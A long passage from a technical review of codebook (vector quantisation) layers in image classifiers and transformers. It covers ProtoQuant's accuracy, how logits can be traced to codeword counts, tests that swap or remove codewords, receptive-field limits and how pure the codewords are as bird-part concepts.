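Telling ten equally common classes apart takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so 512 bits are plenty if they encode what distinguishes the classes. *On Distributed Quantization for Classification* (2019) tested much tighter limits on CIFAR-10. Four encoders each received a quarter of the image and passed on 3 bits, 12 in total. With quantisers designed for classification, accuracy was more than 70%. A VQ-VAE, which is trained to reconstruct images accurately, needed 200 bits to reach about 50%, even though its encoder received the whole image.

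The classifier in this experiment had an accuracy of 94.27% on the original images, so the 12-bit limit still reduced accuracy considerably. The method also quantises pieces of the image rather than a feature map. But the comparison shows that the number of bits sets only the maximum accuracy, and the actual accuracy depends on whether the codewords preserve differences between classes or differences in appearance.

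### Training from scratch, fine-tuning or freezing

A backbone trained from scratch with the codebook in place can learn activation vectors that cluster around the codewords. Suzuki and colleagues used this approach, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. It suits building a new classifier but is less useful for explaining an existing one, because the network with the codebook has different weights from the original and may rely on different features.

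Fine-tuning changes the existing weights. Only a frozen backbone leaves the activation vectors exactly as they were, so that the codewords represent features the existing classifier computes. However, a frozen backbone cannot adapt to the codebook.

Freezing the backbone also shortens training. On CUB-200, a data set of 200 bird species, Janusz and colleagues measured 11.5 seconds per epoch with a frozen backbone and 22.0 seconds when they trained the whole network.

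### ProtoQuant

Janusz and colleagues presented ProtoQuant in February 2026 as a replacement head for pretrained classifiers. It belongs to a family of networks that explain a prediction by showing similar regions in training images. Many of these networks require retraining the backbone, and few had worked well on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The first stage learns the codebook from a frozen backbone. As a rule of thumb, the number of codewords is ten times the number of classes. The codewords start out as orthogonal as possible, but nothing keeps them orthogonal afterwards. The codebook loss uses no class labels, but labels still affect the choice of codebook, because Janusz and colleagues keep the version with the highest validation accuracy. They measure this accuracy by passing the quantised feature map to the original head.

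The second stage trains the new head, which takes three steps for each image:

1. At every position, turn the activation vector's cosine similarities to the codewords into softmax weights. The weight of codeword $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is $a_{ij,k}$.
2. For every codeword, keep only the highest weight anywhere in the image: $s_k = \max_{i,j} a_{ij,k}$.
3. Add up these scores with one set of class weights per class: $\ell_c = \sum_k W_{c,k}\, s_k$, where no $W_{c,k}$ may be negative.

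Because only the maximum is used, one strong match counts as much as thirty. Class weights can't be negative, so a codeword can only add to a class's logit. It can still make that class less likely by adding more to another class's logit.

Suppose an image has two positions and the codebook has three codewords. The softmax weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at the first position and 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90 at the second. Each codeword's score is the larger of its two weights, so the scores are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.90. If the class weights are 2, 0 and 1 for "sparrow" and 0, 3 and 1 for "gull", the logits are 2.5 and 1.35, and the head predicts a sparrow.

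Now suppose a slightly different image changes the weights at the first position to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The best match is still codeword 1 at the first position and codeword 3 at the second, so a hard index map would be the same. But the logits are now 1.9 for "sparrow" and 2.25 for "gull", so the prediction has changed.

The final head of ProtoQuant takes graded similarities as input, not hard codewords. The paper's description of its mechanism as projecting every feature vector onto its nearest concept applies to the first stage but not to the path to the prediction. The finished classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much hard assignment reduces accuracy.

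### Accuracy on ImageNet and on smaller data sets

The table compares ProtoQuant on ImageNet-1K with the unmodified networks and with InfoDisent, an earlier interpretable head for pretrained classifiers. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Large are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

| Backbone | Unmodified | ProtoQuant | Loss in points | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | 2.99 | 67.80% |
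| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | 1.27 | 82.80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | 0.57 | 79.20% |

ResNet-50 makes about 16% more errors with the codebook than without it. Janusz and colleagues describe their results as superior to InfoDisent's, and on ResNet-50 the difference is large. On ConvNeXt-Large it is only 0.07 points, well within the 0.3 points by which their three runs varied. Their baseline for the transformer is a version they fine-tuned to average over all positions. Compared with the standard version, which reached 81.07%, the loss is 0.94 points.

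On four smaller data sets of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, with three backbones each, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.6, for ResNet-50 on flowers. The average over the twelve combinations was a loss of about a quarter of a point. The ResNet-50 gain shows that a new head can itself raise accuracy and so hide part of the loss caused by the codebook.

The cosines may cause some of the loss, because they ignore an activation vector's length. Huh and colleagues found that scaling vectors to length one lowered their classifiers' accuracy, although it improved image reconstruction. They suspect that classification depends on the strength of a response as well as its direction. Their networks used hard assignment and were trained with the codebook in place, so the effect could differ in ProtoQuant.

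### The cost of hard codewords, and the size of the codebook

The validation step in ProtoQuant's first stage gives a cleaner measurement because it keeps the backbone and the original head and changes only the head's input, from activation vectors to codewords. Janusz and colleagues report the result on CUB-200 for nine codebook sizes, using ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network. The table lists five of these sizes. Without quantisation, the network's accuracy is 88.4%.

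| Codewords | Most bits per image | Original head, hard codewords | New head, graded similarities | Training positions per codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 439 | 84.61% | 86.04% | 587 |
| 4,000 | 586 | 87.41% | 87.67% | 73 |
| 32,000 | 733 | 87.65% | 87.75% | 9.2 |
| 64,000 | 782 | 87.89% | 87.72% | 4.6 |
| 128,000 | 831 | 87.79% | 87.44% | 2.3 |

With 4,000 hard codewords, the network loses only about one percentage point of accuracy, even though neither the backbone nor the head is retrained. Average pooling probably helps. If every codeword is close to the mean of the vectors it replaces, the quantisation errors at the 49 positions point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. A codebook in the middle of the network would not have this advantage, because the next convolution combines only a few neighbouring positions at a time.

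The estimate may be slightly optimistic because Janusz and colleagues report accuracy on the same kind of validation data they used to choose the best version of each codebook.

With 500 codewords, the new head beats the original one by 1.4 points. Janusz and colleagues take this as a sign that the discrete bottleneck filters out noise in the features. A simpler explanation is that the new head was trained on this codebook and receives graded similarities, which contain more information than the codeword numbers. Its accuracy of 86.04% is also 2.4 points below that of the unquantised network, so there is no evidence that removing information improved the classifier.

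Accuracy hardly changes beyond 4,000 codewords. Between 4,000 and 128,000, the new head's accuracy drops from 87.67% to 87.44%, a difference of about 13 of the 5,794 test images. The extra codewords add little because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the codebook size, so a codebook 32 times as large carries only five more bits per position. Huh and colleagues likewise report only a slight improvement when increasing the codebook from 1,024 to 4,096 codewords.

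A very large codebook defeats the purpose of having a list that people can examine. CUB-200 has 5,994 training images, and a 7×7 feature map gives 49 positions in each, or 293,706 in total. That leaves an average of 2.3 positions for each of 128,000 codewords. Random cropping during training produces many more activation vectors, but they come from the same photographs. A codeword that stands for two or three patches may describe one bird rather than a feature that birds share. Janusz and colleagues mention this risk but don't report how many of the codewords are in use.

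### Keeping only a few codewords per class

Even with a moderate codebook, each ProtoQuant logit can be a sum over thousands of codewords. Janusz and colleagues shortened the explanations on CUB-200, with a codebook of 3,000, by keeping only the codewords with the largest weights for each class and setting the other class weights to zero.

| Codewords kept per class | Accuracy, no fine-tuning | Codewords in use | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Codewords in use |
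|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.76% | 3,000 | – | – |
| 50 | 85.12% | 2,724 | – | – |
| 20 | 77.48% | 1,954 | – | – |
| 10 | 67.21% | 1,286 | 86.07% | 1,498 |
| 5 | 56.14% | 786 | 78.24% | 786 |
| 1 | 31.26% | 185 | 42.03% | 182 |

Without fine-tuning, ten codewords per class give an accuracy of only 67.21%. An explanation that lists the ten most important codewords for a class therefore omits evidence that the full classifier needs for about a fifth of its predictions. This is expected if the softmax spreads its weight over many codewords, leaving useful information in many small differences.

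Fine-tuning after pruning brings the accuracy back to 86.07%, which is 1.7 points below the full model. This version is more practical, but if the recovery comes from tuning the codebook, as the paper says, then the codewords have moved in response to class labels. They may no longer lie at the centre of a group of similar image regions, so any labels people gave them before fine-tuning would need rechecking.

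The codewords are also shared less widely after fine-tuning. With ten codewords for each of 200 classes, there are 2,000 assignments. Before fine-tuning, these involve 1,286 distinct codewords, so each codeword serves 1.56 classes on average. Afterwards they involve 1,498, and the average falls to 1.34.

### A codebook at every layer

Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks throughout a pretrained transformer and then fine-tuned the whole network. Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors make up the residual stream. Attention blocks copy information between tokens' vectors, while feedforward blocks process each vector separately. The codebooks replace the outputs of one or both kinds of block before the addition. This leaves the residual stream itself in place, which Tamkin and colleagues say is important for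 training deep networks.

The loss of accuracy depended strongly on which blocks had codebooks and how many codewords each could select. In the synthetic task with a 100-state machine, the original network produced valid transitions 96.77% of the time, compared with 96.39% when only the attention blocks had codebooks. When both kinds of block had codebooks and each codebook selected a single codeword, the figure fell to 63.65%. Selecting 128 codewords raised it to 95.82%.

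Next-token accuracy fell only from 46.36% to 45.27% in the single-codeword network that lost a third of its valid transitions. The machine picks its next state at random from ten options, so even a perfect model guesses many tokens wrong, which leaves little room for accuracy to fall. A small drop in accuracy can therefore hide a large change in what a network does.

On Wikipedia text, a fine-tuned model with 410 million parameters predicted 50.52% of tokens correctly without codebooks. With attention codebooks that selected eight codewords each, accuracy fell to 46.68%, about what an ordinary model with 160 million parameters achieved (46.75%). By this comparison, the loss cancels the benefit of making the model two and a half times as large, though Tamkin and colleagues call the degradation modest. Selecting 64 codewords raised accuracy to 48.44%.

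The design determines whether the prediction depends only on codewords. If every attention output passes through a codebook, all information from earlier tokens reaches the current position as codewords. The prediction is then a function of the current token and the codewords selected at its position, even if the feedforward blocks have no codebooks. If only the feedforward blocks have codebooks, continuous information can still bypass the codebooks through attention.

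Convolutional networks can have the same kind of bypass. In a ResNet, skip connections add each block's input to its output. If a codebook quantised only the block's output, the input would still be added unquantised, and the next layer could use information the codebook had discarded. Huh and colleagues avoid this by placing the codebook layer after a complete stage, where there is only one path.

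### Codebooks outside the decision path

A classifier keeps its full accuracy if the codebook serves only to explain it, because the prediction then doesn't depend on the codewords. *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* takes this approach and, in its ImageNet experiment, explains a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ten classes, with a test accuracy of 88.2%. A small trainable network called an adapter processes feature maps from the ResNet's second and last convolutional stages. The method then replaces the resulting vectors with codewords that belong to the predicted class. A decoder turns the codewords into a mask marking the part of the image that the explanation presents as relevant.

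The adapter, codebook and decoder are trained to reproduce target masks. For the ImageNet photographs, these masks come from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects. The loss has no term that compares the explanation with what influenced the classifier, so a mask could fit the outline of a canoe even if the classifier had relied on the water around it.

The paper tests whether the explanation preserves the prediction by giving the explanation to the classifier as a new input. The classifier predicted the same class as for the original image in 98.0% of cases for handwritten digits, 81.3% for items of clothing and 60.9% for simple drawings. These figures suggest that the codewords and decoder often lose information the classifier uses. The test isn't conclusive, because the unusual look of the explanation images may also change the prediction.

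Yu and colleagues do something similar with language models. After training the codebook, they make a final pass over the training data and average the encoder outputs assigned to each codeword. The explanation is this average and the words assigned to that codeword. Again, the model's prediction does not use the codebook.

Researchers were clustering activation vectors from trained image classifiers before codebook layers became common. *Few-shot Learning by Exploiting Visual Concepts within CNNs* (2017) builds on 2015 work that clustered vectors from an intermediate convolutional layer, regardless of their source image or position. The paper reports that the image patches in a cluster roughly correspond to object parts. It describes new images by the distance of each activation vector from each cluster, a forerunner of ProtoQuant's graded similarities.

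A codebook can also influence training without restricting the finished network. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Rank Traps*, use one this way in concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on concepts that people understand and then predict the class from those scores. They found that in earlier models of this type, image patch vectors drifted into a small subspace during training. For example, vectors with 128 channels might all become mixtures of the same five directions, leaving little to distinguish a wing from a leg.

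Implicit Vector Quantization adds a learned codebook as an extra training objective to keep the patch vectors diverse, but doesn't replace the vectors with codewords. A separate attention module combines the continuous vectors into concept prototypes, which the prediction relies on. The codebook affects the prediction only through what the network has learned, and there is no index map from which to reconstruct the head's input. Gao and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks, but these results aren't evidence that a classifier can work with a limited set of states.

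### Hard codebooks in the middle of convolutional classifiers

Few published convolutional classifiers have a hard codebook in their middle layers. The clearest case is the ResNet18 that Huh and colleagues built to study training methods, not to explain predictions. Suzuki and colleagues quantise only the final feature map.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Vector Quantization with Self-Attention for Quality-Independent Representation Learning*, also place their codebook after the backbone. They wanted a ResNet-50 to recognise blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded photographs, so they designed the codebook to give clean and degraded versions of the same feature the same codeword. The codebook has 10,000 codewords of 2,048 numbers each, and they train it together with the backbone.

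Replacing the activation vectors with codewords brought only a limited improvement, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful information. They therefore join each codeword to the original activation vector and pass both through average pooling and an attention module to the final layers. This helps accuracy, but the codewords are no longer guaranteed to contain everything the final layers receive, because the continuous vector can supply what they leave out.

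On a benchmark of corrupted ImageNet images, the network had a mean corruption error of 43.1%. This is the network's error divided by that of the older AlexNet, averaged over 15 types of corruption, so lower is better. Yang and colleagues trained on the same 15 types, so the score mainly measures robustness to familiar kinds of damage. They also tested four types that were not used in training.

*Feature Embedding by Template Matching* (Gorgun et al., 2022) changes the residual blocks of convolutional classifiers so that each block assigns a feature vector to a local region according to the classes the region matches. It reports substantial gains in accuracy over the original networks on three benchmarks. Like a codebook layer, the block selects vectors from a learned set, but class labels determine what the vectors stand for, so the set cannot reveal categories beyond those in the labels.

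Studies of weight compression offer little guidance on where to put a codebook for activations. One such study, *Compressing Deep Convolutional Networks using Vector Quantization* (2014), found that compressing the weights of the final classification layer reduced accuracy much more than compressing those of either of the two layers before it.

None of these studies tests the same codebook at different layers of one convolutional classifier. The best measurements of accuracy loss, for ConvNeXt-Tiny and for Suzuki and colleagues' network, both come from codebooks placed just before average pooling.

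## How can a prediction be traced to codewords?

If a codebook layer with hard assignment sits directly before average pooling and a linear layer, each logit is a weighted count of codewords. Suzuki and colleagues put their layer there, so a reader can calculate their network's prediction by hand from the number of positions assigned to each codeword. This calculation is not exact when other layers follow the codebook or when continuous values reach the head. Even when it is exact, it does not show which pixels led to a codeword.

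### A logit as a weighted count

Let $R$ be the number of positions and $n_k$ the number that received codeword $k$. Average pooling adds up the codewords at all positions and divides by $R$:

$$\bar q = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i,j} q_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{R}\, e_k .$$

The linear layer takes the dot product of this vector with the weights $w_c$ and adds the constant $b_c$. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the logit is

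$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{R}\,(w_c \cdot e_k).$$

The number $w_c \cdot e_k$ is the class weight of codeword $k$ for class $c$. It is the same for every image, so after training, a table of 256 × 10 class weights and ten constants can replace the head of the running example.

*Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) shows that average pooling and a linear layer can swap places, so each logit is the average of the class scores at each position. This is true without a codebook, but the scores can then take any value. A codebook of 256 codewords limits each position to 256 possible scores for each class.

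Suppose an image contains three codewords and all constants are zero. The table gives the class weights and contributions for "horse" and "deer".

| Codeword | Positions | Weight, horse | Contribution, horse | Weight, deer | Contribution, deer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | −1 | −0.375 | −2 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
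| Total | 64 | – | 2.375 | – | 1.375 | 1 |

If the last 8 positions had received codeword 2 instead of codeword 3, the horse logit would fall by $(8/64) \times (6 - (-1)) = 0.875$ to 1.5.

The formula is the same as for a bag of visual words with a linear classifier. *Recasting Residual-based Local Descriptors as Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) rewrites an older method of this kind, used to detect manipulated photographs, as a convolutional network. A convolution and a hard maximum replace the quantiser, and average pooling computes the histogram of codewords. The network's classifier receives the counts directly, so it can learn a separate weight for every codeword. The head in the running example has 128 weights per class for 256 codewords, so it cannot set each codeword's weight for a class independently.

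Boubekki and Clemmensen also tested how well counts alone predict the class. They froze a trained ResNet34, a convolutional network, and clustered the final activation vectors of each class with k-means. Each position in a new image then counts as a vote for the class with the nearest cluster centre. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, voting was 85.5% accurate, compared with 86.1% for the original network. On 200 bird species, it was 75.2% accurate, compared with 79.1%. The loss of almost four points on birds is substantial, although Boubekki and Clemmensen say that voting matches the original network.

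### Reading the contributions

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a large contribution to one class may not affect the prediction. In the table, codeword 1 contributes most to the horse logit, but it adds the same amount to the deer logit, so it does not affect the choice between them. Codeword 2 lowers the horse logit, yet it favours "horse" over "deer" because it lowers the deer logit more. A list of contributions is therefore easier to interpret when it compares the predicted class with a specific alternative class.

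The contributions also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to all three horse weights and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves the logit unchanged for every image, because the counts always add to 64. But the contributions become 2.5, 0 and 0.875, and codeword 2 no longer appears to count against "horse". Training could produce either version. Moving 8 positions from codeword 3 to codeword 2 lowers the logit by 0.875 in both versions, so the effect of replacing one codeword with another is better defined than the contribution of a single codeword.

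Because the formula uses only counts, shuffling the index map does not change the prediction. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) illustrates this with a linear classifier that counts local features. For this classifier, five unconnected wheels are stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

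### Inspecting a prediction

A person can trace a prediction in five steps:

1. Draw the index map over the image, with one colour per codeword.
2. For each codeword in the map, collect patches from training images that received the same codeword.
3. Name the codeword after what its patches have in common.
4. List the codewords' contributions to the predicted class and its closest rival.
5. Remove a codeword or swap it for another, and rerun the rest of the network.

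In the second step, a person can look at only a sample of the patches, because the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have 3.2 million positions, an average of 12,500 per codeword. Sampling the patches closest to a codeword may make it look more consistent than it is, and a random sample avoids this.

Suzuki and colleagues propose a similar procedure for future work. They would collect the image regions for each codeword, name them by hand, and then look for wrong names in test images to see what the network mistook a region for. They note that the only guide to choosing representative regions is a low assignment cost, and that nobody has yet shown this cost to be reliable.

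Suppose the patches suggest the names "grass", "sky" and "mane" for the three codewords in the example. If these names are right, grass covers half the image but does not help separate horses from deer. The eight mane positions would then contribute 0.625 points of the one-point lead.

The first three steps only find associations. A codeword might appear in every picture of a horse and still have no effect on the prediction if its weights are the same for all classes. Tamkin and colleagues make this distinction in their work on transformers. They form hypotheses from the contexts in which a codeword occurs, then intervene to test whether it influences the output.

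The calculated contributions are correct only if the formula covers every path from the codewords to the logits. Changing one codeword and rerunning the network, with everything else kept the same, directly tests that codeword's effect on the prediction. In the exact case, the result must match the table of class weights. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the calculation or a path that bypasses the codebook.

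Swapping codewords tests only how they affect the prediction. Testing whether the mane caused codeword 3 to appear requires changing the mane's pixels and checking whether the codeword changes.

### Removing and swapping codewords

The head needs a vector at every position, so removing a codeword usually means replacing it, and the measured effect depends on the replacement. The table shows four ways of removing codeword 3 from the example.

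| What happens to its 8 positions | Horse logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| They receive a vector of zeros | 1.625 | −0.75 |
| They receive codeword 2 | 1.5 | −0.875 |
| They receive codeword 1 | 2.125 | −0.25 |
| The average leaves them out | 1.857 | −0.518 |

Replacing the codeword with a vector of zeros removes exactly the contribution listed earlier, but the zero point is still arbitrary. Deleting the codeword from the codebook reassigns each of its positions to the next-nearest codeword, which the head was at least trained on. If that codeword is almost a duplicate, with a class weight of 5.8 instead of 6, the logit falls by only $(8/64) \times 0.2 = 0.025$. The drop would be small because the codebook contains a substitute, so it wouldn't be evidence that manes are unimportant.

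Tamkin and colleagues ran the clearest swapping experiment on a transformer trained on sequences from their 100-state machine. They found codewords that occur in particular states, replaced them with the codewords for another state, and recomputed the rest of the network. Over 500 random transitions, swapping the codewords in the feedforward blocks shifted the predicted next token strongly towards the new state. For codewords tied to both a state and a digit, the shift was almost complete. Swapping them in a single feedforward block, or in all the attention blocks, had a much smaller effect.

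A weak effect in one layer can mean that other layers hold the same information. A classifier with a single codebook layer and no bypass avoids this problem, but neighbouring positions can still duplicate one another, so it makes sense to swap a codeword everywhere it occurs. The experiment used the transformer that produced valid transitions only 63.65% of the time, so it is strong evidence about that network but weaker evidence about the original one.

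Janusz and colleagues present neutralising individual codewords as a way to debug ProtoQuant without retraining. However, if a codeword is deleted, the softmax redistributes its weight among the others. In the earlier example with weights of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, deleting the third codeword would raise the other two weights to about 0.7 and 0.3, which could create strong matches that did not exist before. Setting the codeword's class weights to zero avoids this.

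### Layers after the codebook

If the codebook is in the middle of the network, the next convolution combines neighbouring codewords and a non-linear function follows. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ is 1 if codeword 1 is present on the left and $b$ is 1 if codeword 3 is present on the right. The output is 1 when both are present, and removing either one or both lowers it to 0. The separate effects add up to 2, but removing both lowers the output by only 1, so there is no unique way to divide the output between the two codewords.

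If nothing bypasses the codebook, the prediction depends only on the index map. A person can swap any codeword in the map for another and measure the exact effect on the prediction, but adding up the effects of separate swaps does not predict their combined effect.

Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary image classifiers for interactions of this kind. They replaced small squares of an image with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate changes in the logit with the change from replacing them all. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, showed few interactions between squares more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. The same comparison would work for codewords, although a codebook of 256 codewords has 32,640 pairs to test.

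### Continuous values that reach the head

Soft assignment followed by average pooling and a linear layer still gives an exact sum over codewords, with the average softmax weight in place of $n_k/R$, but the index map no longer determines the result. In the earlier sparrow and gull example for ProtoQuant, the prediction changed even though a hard index map would have stayed the same. ProtoQuant also takes the maximum over positions instead of the average, so the count formula does not apply to it.

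A codebook with hard assignment has the same weakness if the original activations can go around it. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier that quantises a grid of features and then uses a residual connection to combine the codewords with the unquantised features. If the connection adds the two, as residual connections usually do, a linear layer on the result gives

$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j} w_{c,ij} \cdot q_{ij} + \sum_{i,j} w_{c,ij} \cdot z_{ij} ,$$

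where $w_{c,ij}$ contains the weights for class $c$ at one position. The first sum is an exact account in terms of codewords, with separate class weights for each position. The second has no finite list of possible values. The commitment loss keeps $z_{ij}$ close to its codeword, but the remaining difference can still affect the prediction.

Similar arithmetic shows how much a codebook misses when it explains an existing classifier with a frozen backbone and a pooled linear head. The original logit differs from the codeword logit by

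$$\frac{1}{R} \sum_{i,j} w_c \cdot (z_{ij} - q_{ij}).$$

If the original horse logit were 2.6 and the codewords gave 2.375, the quantisation errors would account for the remaining 0.225. A person could check this remainder for every image before relying on the explanation.

### NeuroView

*NeuroView* (Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) replaces a network's final classifier with one wide linear layer connected to every unit in every layer, where a unit is one channel. A sigmoid function first converts each unit's outputs to numbers between zero and one, and taking their maximum or mean over all positions then reduces them to a single number. For VGG11, a small convolutional network, the linear layer has 2,752 inputs, each with one weight per class.

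The network and the linear layer are trained together from scratch. On ten classes from Places, a collection of scene photographs, the ResNet-18 version reached 93.1%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary network. VGG11 improved from 92.9% to 94.0%, and AlexNet from 79.6% to 89.6%. The paper gives a single figure for each network, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Barberan and colleagues call the sigmoid step "soft VQ", but it has no codebook or index map, and the linear layer receives continuous numbers. The name comes from the theory that an ordinary unit chooses between two states, on and off, and the sigmoid is a graded version of that choice. The accuracy figures are evidence that a linear layer can classify images from the units of all layers, but not that a network can work with a limited set of states.

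To interpret the weights, Barberan and colleagues used an existing method to label each unit with a visual concept, then added up the weights for each concept. For "ballroom", chequered textures had the largest positive total and sky the largest negative one. A weight captures only a unit's direct connection to the classifier, although they describe the link between unit and decision as direct and causal. A unit in an early layer also feeds later units, which have their own connections to the classifier. If an early unit with a weight of −1 rises by 0.1, and this raises a later unit with a weight of 3 by 0.2, the direct effect on the logit is −0.1 but the total effect is +0.5. A codeword just before the pooling and linear layers affects the logit only through those layers.

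Barberan and colleagues also set one colour channel of the test images to zero. In the NeuroView version of VGG11, accuracy on barns fell from 94% to 17% without green and to 77% without blue. This shows that the network needs colour to recognise barns, but zeroing a channel changes the input to the whole network, so it cannot confirm the role of any particular unit.

### How much of the image a codeword depends on

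The patches collected in the second step of the inspection may not contain the part of the image that determined the codeword. A position's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence it. Each 3×3 convolution extends this area by one grid position on every side, and in the last stage of the running example one grid position corresponds to four pixels. For a standard Wide-ResNet-28-2, the receptive field at the final layer is 109×109 pixels. The images are 32×32, so every position can depend on every pixel. A codeword named "mane" might appear on a patch of background because a horse is elsewhere in the picture.

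Larger networks have the same problem. *This actually looks like that* (2024) gives the receptive field of a ResNet-50 as 427×427 pixels, which is larger than the 224×224 images that ImageNet classifiers commonly receive. Such a large receptive field also weakens the claim that counting codewords ignores spatial arrangement. Pooling ignores the codewords' positions, but a single codeword could represent a wheel with a bicycle frame next to it.

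Most of the research on this problem concerns prototype networks, which compare activation vectors with learned examples. To show where a prototype matched, these networks often enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the image and draw a box around the highest values. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that the box covers only about 5% of the image, while the average receptive field covers the whole image in most of the networks used in earlier work and about 70% in VGG19, which had the lowest average. The paper proposes displaying the exact receptive field of each position and designing the network to keep that field small.

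Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether pixels outside the box affect the match. For each bird photograph, they took the prototype with the strongest match and altered only the pixels outside its box, choosing the changes that would weaken the match most. This lowered the similarity and could move the box to another part of the image. Networks based on VGG16 were less affected, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG16's smaller receptive field. Adding a training loss that compares the similarities for the full image with those for an image masked outside the highlighted area reduced these effects.

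A position's receptive field is the largest area of the image that could affect its codeword, but many pixels inside it may have almost no influence. One could test a smaller patch by masking everything outside it and checking whether the position keeps its codeword. A change of codeword would be harder to interpret, because a mostly masked image is unlike anything in the training data.

Moving the codebook to an earlier layer shrinks the receptive field, but then the later layers mix the codewords. As a compromise, Boubekki and Clemmensen clustered the combined activations of the last three blocks of their ResNet34. The maps were more detailed, but the accuracy of voting on the bird species fell from 75.2% to 52.8%.

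### Limiting each position's view

Brendel and Bethge designed BagNets so that each position in the final feature map depends on only a small square patch of the image. They started from a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which do not use neighbouring positions. The patches are 9, 17 or 33 pixels per side in the three versions they tested. A linear layer computes class scores for each patch, and the average of these scores over all patches gives the logits.

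A 33×33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224×224 image. With patches of this size, a BagNet ranked the correct ImageNet class among its top five for 87.6% of images. With 17×17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The main practical drawback is that BagNets are slower. They process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50, because they reduce the size of the feature map less.

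The small patches reveal the evidence for a class. For the tench, a large fish, high-scoring patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. In another image, the network mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the patches with the strongest evidence showed the green edges of sliced cucumber. Each patch contains everything that could have influenced its score, unlike the patches collected for a codeword in the running example.

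BagNets have no codebook, and each patch has its own continuous vector of 2,048 numbers. Brendel and Bethge say that they could assign patches to visual words but saw no benefit for interpretability, although they report no measurements of this. They did test whether exact patch scores matter by replacing each score with zero or one, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. With the best thresholds, top-five accuracy fell by only three to four percentage points. This suggests that coarse evidence from each patch can be enough, but it does not show that a small codebook would work, because a separate zero or one for each of 1,000 classes allows up to 1,000 bits per position, while a codebook of 256 allows only 8.

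## Do the codewords stand for things people recognise?

Tracing a prediction to codeword 41 helps only if someone can say what codeword 41 represents. Papers often call codebook layers interpretable, which can mean three separate things: the layer has a countable set of states, each codeword has one meaning, or people can use these meanings to predict what the classifier will do.

Hard assignment guarantees that the states are countable, as long as no continuous values bypass the codebook. That doesn't make them meaningful, because 256 random vectors are just as countable as 256 learned ones.

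A fair way to test whether a codeword has one meaning is to fix its name first and then check that name on new images. Suppose someone names a codeword "mane", and it appears at 100 positions in the new images, 80 of which show a mane. The name then has a precision of 80%; if precision were low, the name would be misleading. If the images contain 400 mane positions in total, recall is only 20%, so the name is incomplete because other codewords must cover the remaining 320.

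Predicting the classifier's output is harder still, because a codeword with a clear meaning may have no influence on the choice of class. A test would show people the named codewords for an image and ask which class the classifier will choose, or how the logits will change if one codeword is swapped for another. It would have to include images that the classifier gets wrong, because people can predict its correct answers just by recognising the object.

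### Purity on bird parts

The most direct measurement for an image classifier uses the bird photographs of CUB-200, in which annotators marked the locations of 15 body parts such as the beak and the tail. Janusz and colleagues used these annotations to compute the purity of ProtoQuant's codewords. For each codeword, the calculation has three steps:

1. Rank image patches by their similarity to the codeword and keep the ten most similar.
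2. Look up which annotated part each of the ten patches shows.
3. Divide the number of patches that show the most frequent part by ten.

If six patches show a wing, three a tail and one a beak, the purity is 0.6. The table gives the average purity over all codewords or prototypes on the test images. The ± figure is a standard deviation, presumably across prototypes. ProtoPNet, from 2019, was the first of this family of methods, and the other competing methods are later variants.

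| Network | Purity |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| PIP-Net, coarse feature map | 0.34 ± 0.23 |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 ± 0.21 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.43 ± 0.22 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 ± 0.22 |
| ProtoQuant | 0.47 ± 0.25 |
| PIP-Net, original | 0.93 ± 0.15 |

A purity of 0.47 means that, on average, fewer than five of a codeword's ten closest patches show the same part. Janusz and colleagues conclude that quantisation anchors the codewords to meaningful visual concepts, although they concede that the large standard deviation reflects inconsistency. They give no score for randomly chosen patches. If each patch showed one of 15 equally common parts, ten random patches would score about 0.24. The codewords therefore probably do better than chance, but many of them don't stand for a single part.

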